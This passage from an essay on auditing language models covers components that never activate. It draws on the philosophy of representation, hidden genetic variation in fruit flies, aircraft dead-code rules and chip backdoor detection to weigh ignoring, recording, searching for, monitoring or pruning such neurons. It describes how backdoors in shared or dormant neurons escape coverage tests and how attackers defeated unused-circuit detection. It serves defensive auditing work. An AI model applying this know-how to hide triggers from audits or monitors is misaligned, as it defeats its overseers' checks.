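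The dormant detector can therefore pass Dretske's test. It carried information about the trigger during fine-tuning, and the updates connected it to the behaviour for that reason. A neuron that served another purpose before fine-tuning could also pass, if fine-tuning gave it control over the backdoor because it responded to the trigger. A latent that was dead from the start of SAE training fails the test because it never carried information during that training. If a new text later activates it, it may begin to carry information, but that information won't explain its weights.

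Jerry Fodor objected to Dretske's reliance on a learning period. Suppose a state learned to respond to one thing but would also have responded to a second, had the second come up during learning. It is then unclear why we should say that the state represents the first thing rather than "the first or the second". This is a form of the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against moving too quickly from engineers' looser use of "representation" to the philosophical one. An example is the backdoor that learned to respond to names for Joe Biden and then responded to phrases about Barack Obama. The response to Obama may have been an error by a detector of Biden, or a correct response by a detector of American presidents.

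The training data can narrow down what a component detects. Khilar's decoys shared a word with the trigger, so a detector that responded only to that word would have raised the loss. That gives some reason to say that training produced a detector for the whole trigger. If the Biden data had contained Obama phrases with normal answers, a response to Obama would more clearly be an error.

Yetman's account relies less on history. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Robustness covers possible situations that the system never meets. For example, a map of Toronto can support reliable navigation along streets that its owner never visits. A trigger detector could similarly represent the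 trigger in prompts that nobody has written, if it would work across many of them. These conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a component that fails one of them might still represent something.

### Hidden variation in fruit flies

Biologists know of structure that has no visible effect under ordinary conditions. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins, including many that guide an animal's development, keep their working shape. In 1998, Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that some fruit flies with a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene had deformed eyes, thickened wing veins or other abnormalities. Impairing Hsp90 with a drug had similar results.

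The abnormalities depended on the flies' genetic background, which suggested that different strains already carried different hidden variants. Geneticists call such hidden differences cryptic genetic variation. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred affected flies together for several generations, the abnormalities became common and continued to appear even in flies with normal Hsp90. Breeding had combined enough of the variants to cause the abnormalities without the Hsp90 defect.

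In philosophical terms, the variants were part of a causal basis, and normal Hsp90 masked their effect. While masked, they did not change the eyes or wings, so natural selection could not favour them for doing so. They had a capacity to affect those organs but no selected function of doing so. Similarly, a model component that training never selected may still be able to do something. An under-trained token embedding, for example, has no learned meaning but can disrupt a model's answers.

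The fly experiments also had a possible fink. In 2010, Valeria Specchia and colleagues found that impairing Hsp90 can activate transposons, stretches of DNA that move around the genome and cause new mutations. Some abnormalities may therefore have come from damage during the experiment rather than from existing variants. But particular abnormalities were linked to particular strains, which supports the original explanation for many cases, since new mutations should be less predictable. This doubt is easier to settle in a neural network, because if a text activates a dead component and the weights have not changed, the disposition was already there.

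## What should an auditor do with components that never activate?

After testing a model, an auditor may have thousands of components that never activated, more than they can study individually. Engineers who build aircraft software and computer chips also deal with parts that never ran during testing, and their methods are a useful starting point.

### Unexecuted code in aircraft

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which dates from December 2011. Under it, developers write tests based on the software's requirements, run them, and check which parts of the code ran. They then have to explain any code that did not run.

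DO-178C distinguishes between dead and deactivated code. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010) quotes the definitions from the previous version of the standard. Dead code can't run when the aircraft is in operation and doesn't correspond to any requirement. Deactivated code is included by design. It may be an unneeded part of a reused library, or it may run only in certain configurations, such as when a technician sets a particular hardware pin.

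As Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, developers should remove dead code because it results from an error. They should also remove any other code included by mistake, even if it can run. They may keep either kind only if it never reaches the executable program and they have procedures to keep it out of later releases. Deactivated code may stay, but developers have to plan for it from the start, trace it to a requirement, and build in a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident.

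Keaton points out that an intruder could make a program jump to code that otherwise never runs. A program can also run supposedly unused code by mistake if two functions share a name. According to NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, missions typically don't test such code, because they only have to verify their own requirements.

Engineers try to find out why code did not run before they decide what to do with it. NASA lists four possible reasons, each requiring a different response. All four have rough counterparts in a neural network.

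| Why the code did not run | Counterpart in a network | Response for the network |
|---|---|---|
| A test is missing | The sample lacks text that the model will meet in use | Add that text |
| A requirement is missing | The component supports an ability that nobody listed | Identify the ability and decide whether it is wanted |
| The code is dead | The component is a leftover of training | Record it, and perhaps remove it |
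| The code is deactivated | The component supports an ability that the developer locked on purpose | Test the lock |

The comparison fails on requirements because nobody writes a neuron to meet one. A strict reading of DO-178C would therefore treat every neuron in a model as a mistake. The nearest substitute for a requirement is a record of what happened to the neuron during training, which most auditors don't have. They can still follow the same procedure, which is to look for the cause, choose a response and write down the reasons.

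DO-178C also lets developers use a product's service history as evidence, but Pothon notes that they must consider whether any code stayed deactivated during that period. Similarly, a year of trouble-free use is little evidence about a model component that never activated in that time.

### Idle circuits in chips

Chip designers have to consider sabotage as well as mistakes. A dishonest employee could add a small circuit that takes control of the processor when a particular 128-bit value appears. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, since even a modest processor has at least $2^{655{,}872}$ possible states.

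An auditor might look for such circuits by checking which lines of the design never ran during testing. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) shows how an attacker can evade this check. Its example circuit has two control signals and two intermediate values, X and Y. The circuit outputs X if the first control signal is 0 and Y otherwise.

| Control signals | X | Y | Output |
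|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | good | good | good |
| 01 | good | attack | good |
| 10 | attack | good | good |
| 11 | attack | attack | attack |

Tests that use only the first three combinations run every line, but the output is always good. A backdoor made of shared neurons works the same way, because each neuron activates on ordinary text and only an untested combination causes harm.

Hicks and colleagues propose an alternative called unused circuit identification, which looks for circuitry that never affects an output during testing. It simulates the tests and compares the signal that enters each stretch of circuitry with the signal that leaves it. If the two are equal throughout, a plain wire could replace the circuitry without changing any test result. In the example, the output always equals the "good" input during the first three tests, so the method flags the circuit.

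Their system, BlueChip, then replaces the original circuit with the wire. It still calculates what the circuit would have done, and interrupts the processor if the wire gives a different result. Software then carries out the current instruction in another way. BlueChip stopped all three attacks that the team built. The processor resumed normal work after two of them, but after the third it kept interrupting itself and made no progress.

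Hicks and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might hide a circuit by making it affect outputs that no test checks. A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues built malicious circuits that the method fails to detect (*Defeating UCI*, 2011).

Checking whether components affect the output is still a useful addition to counting activations. In the earlier example of masking, the neurons $h$ and $g$ both activate on texts about harbour invoices, so neither is dead. But without the code word they always cancel out, so deleting both would not change any output in the sample. An auditor could flag such pairs, though checking every pair would take a lot of compute. Rnj-1, for example, has 524,288 neurons and therefore about 137 billion pairs.

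### Activating as many neurons as possible

Software testers often aim for high code coverage, meaning that their tests run as much of the code as possible. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced a similar measure for neural networks. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{some } x \in T \text{ gives } n \text{ an activation above } t\,\}|}{|N|}$$

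where $t$ is a chosen threshold. The neurons that are dead in the test set are the ones that this measure leaves uncovered.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how much of a network has been tested. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Their program, DeepXplore, changes an input step by step to activate more neurons and to make several models trained for the same task disagree. On 15 models that process images or detect malware, its inputs activated about 34% more neurons than the same number of random inputs. It also found thousands of errors. In one, a self-driving model steered correctly on an image but towards a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

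DeepXplore searched for disagreements and coverage at the same time, so these results don't show that coverage was what found the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to coverage more likely came from the search for errors. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested coverage directly by adding a reward for it to two existing methods of generating difficult inputs. In most of the experiments, higher coverage led to fewer errors found. The inputs also looked less natural, and the models' answers were concentrated in fewer classes.

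Other studies give little support to coverage as a goal. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) notes that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high coverage. It also cites several studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a model gets wrong.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) is slightly more favourable to coverage. Tests designed to increase coverage were less effective than tests that used gradients to find errors, but retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the errors that the coverage tests had found, so the two kinds of test seem to find different errors. Researchers are still debating newer versions of the measure, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews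 one of them.

Pei and colleagues argue for coverage with an example that also shows its main weakness. They imagine an image classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both highly active. Tests on an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons but would not reveal the error, because the two neurons would not be highly active together.

Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in a test set than as a target. In aviation, Pothon explains, only tests based on requirements count towards coverage, so a test written only to run a leftover line doesn't count. An auditor could similarly start by writing tests for the behaviours that matter, then use the list of dead neurons to look for kinds of text those tests left out.

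### Ignoring, recording and searching

Ignoring dead components has no immediate downside and is probably harmless for most of them, but it discards information that is easy to keep. A useful record includes the model version, the sample, the threshold and each component's highest pre-activation. A later auditor can then see whether a previously dead component has started to activate after an update.

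Searching for an input that activates a component takes much more effort, and a failed search is often weak evidence that none exists. Searching makes most sense when the auditor has a clue about what to look for.

### Removing components

Deleting a dead latent from an SAE's dictionary does not change the model, so it does not make the model safer. If the latent detected a backdoor's trigger, deleting it would leave the backdoor intact and remove one way to notice it. A smaller dictionary does take less memory and compute.

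Deleting a dead neuron changes the model, but if the neuron uses ReLU, the model's output stays the same on every text in the sample. This is true whether the neuron was a leftover, part of a backdoor, or necessary for a rare but useful ability.

If a ReLU neuron never activated on a sample, unchanged performance on that sample after removing the neuron is no evidence that the removal is safe. A test on different text could be informative only if some of that text activates the neuron. The auditor could then learn more by studying the neuron's response before deleting it.

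Wang and colleagues advise caution when pruning because so few neurons stay inactive. When they checked every token of a prompt instead of only the last one, fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons in BLOOMZ-7B were inactive throughout. The neurons that stay inactive over millions of tokens are a much smaller and more unusual group, but some of them could still matter. For example, a neuron might help the model refuse a dangerous request that is too rare to appear in the sample, and removing that neuron would make the model less safe.

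In models with gated neurons, removing neurons that count as dead under a threshold can change the model's output even on the sample used to identify them, because these neurons may still make small contributions. Suppose an auditor deletes 5,000 neurons that each have an activation of 0.05 and an output column of length 1. The total change has a length of about 3.5 if the columns point in random directions and 250 if they all point the same way.

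Removal can still be the right choice when an auditor has good reason to suspect a backdoor. Liu and colleagues disabled or weakened several backdoors by deleting inactive neurons. They also designed an attack that defeats pruning alone, which is why their Fine-Pruning method adds fine-tuning on clean data. An auditor who removes neurons for this reason accepts a possible loss of the model's abilities in exchange for a possible reduction in risk, and test scores on the original sample don't measure either.

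### Watching for the first activation

A company can leave a dead component in place and set an alarm for its first activation, instead of deciding in advance what to do with it. For neurons, this takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates their activations anyway. To monitor latents, the company has to run part of the SAE alongside the model. Checking the pre-activations of 1,000 latents in Gemma-2 2B takes about 2.3 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 2 billion for the model itself.

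Most alarms would probably be harmless. If each of the 5,630 dead neurons in Rnj-1 activated once per 100 million tokens, a trillion tokens would produce about 56 million activations. An alarm that responds only to each neuron's first activation would go off at most 5,630 times, and each time the auditor would get a text that activates the neuron, which is what they would have been searching for.

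The first activation of a backdoor component may occur during a real attack. A company could reduce the damage by copying BlueChip, replacing the component's output with zero while still calculating what it would have been, and raising an alarm whenever that value is not zero. BlueChip's software can then work out the correct result, because a processor's specification defines what every instruction should do. A language model has no specification of the correct next word, so the company would need another fallback, such as withholding the answer until someone has reviewed it.

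Monitoring also works only where the company runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the alarm.

### A worked comparison

The best option depends on how likely the dead components are to matter. Let $h$ be the probability that the model has a harmful hidden behaviour that depends on its dead neurons. The expected cost of an option is then

$$C + h\,(1 - e)\,L + R$$

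where $C$ is the cost of carrying it out, $L$ is the loss if the behaviour goes unchecked, $e$ is the share of that loss that the option prevents, and $R$ is the expected cost of any useful abilities it destroys.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $L$ is $50 million. Recording the neurons costs $1,000 and prevents nothing by itself. A search costs $40,000 and prevents 10% of the loss, while an alarm costs $10,000 and prevents 60%. Removing the neurons costs $5,000 and prevents all of it, but has a 5% chance of destroying an ability worth $1 million, so $R$ is $50,000.

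| Option | $h$ = 1 in 100,000 | $h$ = 1 in 1,000 | $h$ = 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | $500 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Record | $1,500 | $51,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Search | $40,450 | $85,000 | $940,000 |
| Watch | $10,200 | $30,000 | $410,000 |
| Remove | $55,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |

Ignoring the neurons is the best option in the first column, watching them is best in the second, and removing them is best in the third. With these numbers, watching becomes better than ignoring when $h$ exceeds about 1 in 3,000, and removing becomes better than watching when $h$ exceeds about 1 in 440. Nobody knows $h$ this precisely for a real model, so the auditor should check whether the best option stays the same over a plausible range of $h$.

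The table understates the value of recording because it leaves out the benefit to later audits. It also presents the options as alternatives, although a company could record every dead neuron, watch most of them and remove a few.

More importantly, $h$ covers only behaviours that depend on dead neurons. Suppose the model in the last column has a 10% chance of containing a harmful hidden behaviour, including the 2% chance that the behaviour depends on dead neurons. Removing those neurons would leave an 8% chance and an expected loss of $4 million.

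### Which components to examine first

That remaining risk is the main reason to spend limited time elsewhere. Backdoors often use neurons that are active on ordinary text, and tests of the whole model can find some backdoors without identifying any component. Active neurons also account for most of the model's performance, which fell by up to 91.6% when Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that were active in all ten languages. A long study of dead neurons could lead to both poor allocation of resources and false confidence based on partial understanding, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of interpretability research for safety.

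Any ordinary test gives a model's active components some scrutiny but its dead components none. If an auditor has already tested the model's normal behaviour thoroughly, an hour spent examining its most suspicious dead neurons may reveal more than testing it on another million tokens of similar text. The case for examining dead components is strongest when someone untrustworthy could have influenced the training, or when the training records are missing.

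An auditor can use the weights to help decide which neurons are suspicious. Suppose a ReLU neuron never activates on a large sample in either a public model or its fine-tuned version, but its input weights differ. Gradient descent can't change the weights of a neuron that stays at zero, though many training recipes shrink all weights uniformly. If shrinkage doesn't explain the difference, either some text activated the neuron during fine-tuning or someone edited the weights directly.

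The text may have been harmless, such as a document in a language missing from the sample, but this neuron still deserves more attention than one whose weights did not change. With a LoRA adapter, the auditor should look only at changes to the neuron's input weights, because the adapter can change the output weights of a neuron that never activates. The test doesn't work for GELU or SiLU neurons, which can receive small gradients even when their activation is close to zero.

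An auditor also has reason to examine a neuron whose output column promotes a coherent set of harmful words, provided that random directions rarely produce such a set. The auditor can move a component down the list if its inactivity has a known harmless cause, such as weights unchanged since initialization.

### What to write in the audit report

Clear terms take time to establish even in a mature field. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for reviewers at the US aviation regulator, says that DO-178C revised the definition of deactivated code to correct "numerous misconceptions" and added a list of things often mistaken for dead code. Barez and colleagues describe the standards of interpretability research as still evolving, and cite calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

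An audit report can meet that standard by stating what the auditor did and on which inputs. Some possible wordings follow, with the evidence each requires.

| Wording | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "No activation above $t$ in $n$ tokens of $D$" | The count, the model version and the way of sampling $D$ | All other inputs |
| "Activates on at most $3/n$ of tokens drawn like $D$ (95% confidence)" | Independently sampled tokens, and a correction if the claim covers many components | Text that someone chooses deliberately |
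| "Search $S$ did not activate it; $S$ activates a share $s$ of comparable components" | A log of the search, and a trial on components that some input can activate | Components unlike those in the trial |
| "Weights unchanged since initialization" | The starting weights | Whether some input activates it by chance |
| "Input $x$ activates it, and setting it to zero changes the output by $y$" | The input, and runs with and without the component | Its effect on other inputs |
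| "Proved inactive on region $R$" | An upper bound below zero on the pre-activation for every input in $R$ | Inputs outside $R$ |

A proof also has to allow for rounding. Even if it shows that a pre-activation never exceeds −0.0001 in exact arithmetic, the model might still produce a value slightly above zero when it runs with 16-bit numbers.

A complete entry for one neuron could read: "Layer 3, neuron 4,031, model version 2.1. No activation above 0 in 10,000 English web pages (10 million tokens). At most 3 in 10,000 such pages activate it, with 95% confidence. Cause unknown. We did not search for an activating input. Alarm set for first activation." This is longer than "unused neuron", but it shows the reader what work remains. Calling the neuron "unused", "inert" or "safe to remove" makes a claim about inputs nobody has run.

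For a latent, the entry should also name the SAE, so that readers don't mistake a fact about the dictionary for a fact about the model. If the report uses an SAE to argue that a model lacks some feature, it should state how well the dictionary covers features the model is known to have, for example by counting how many London boroughs have a latent.

Each entry applies to one set of weights. Fine-tuning can activate a dead neuron by changing earlier layers, even if the neuron's own weights stay the same, so the auditor has to repeat the count after every update.
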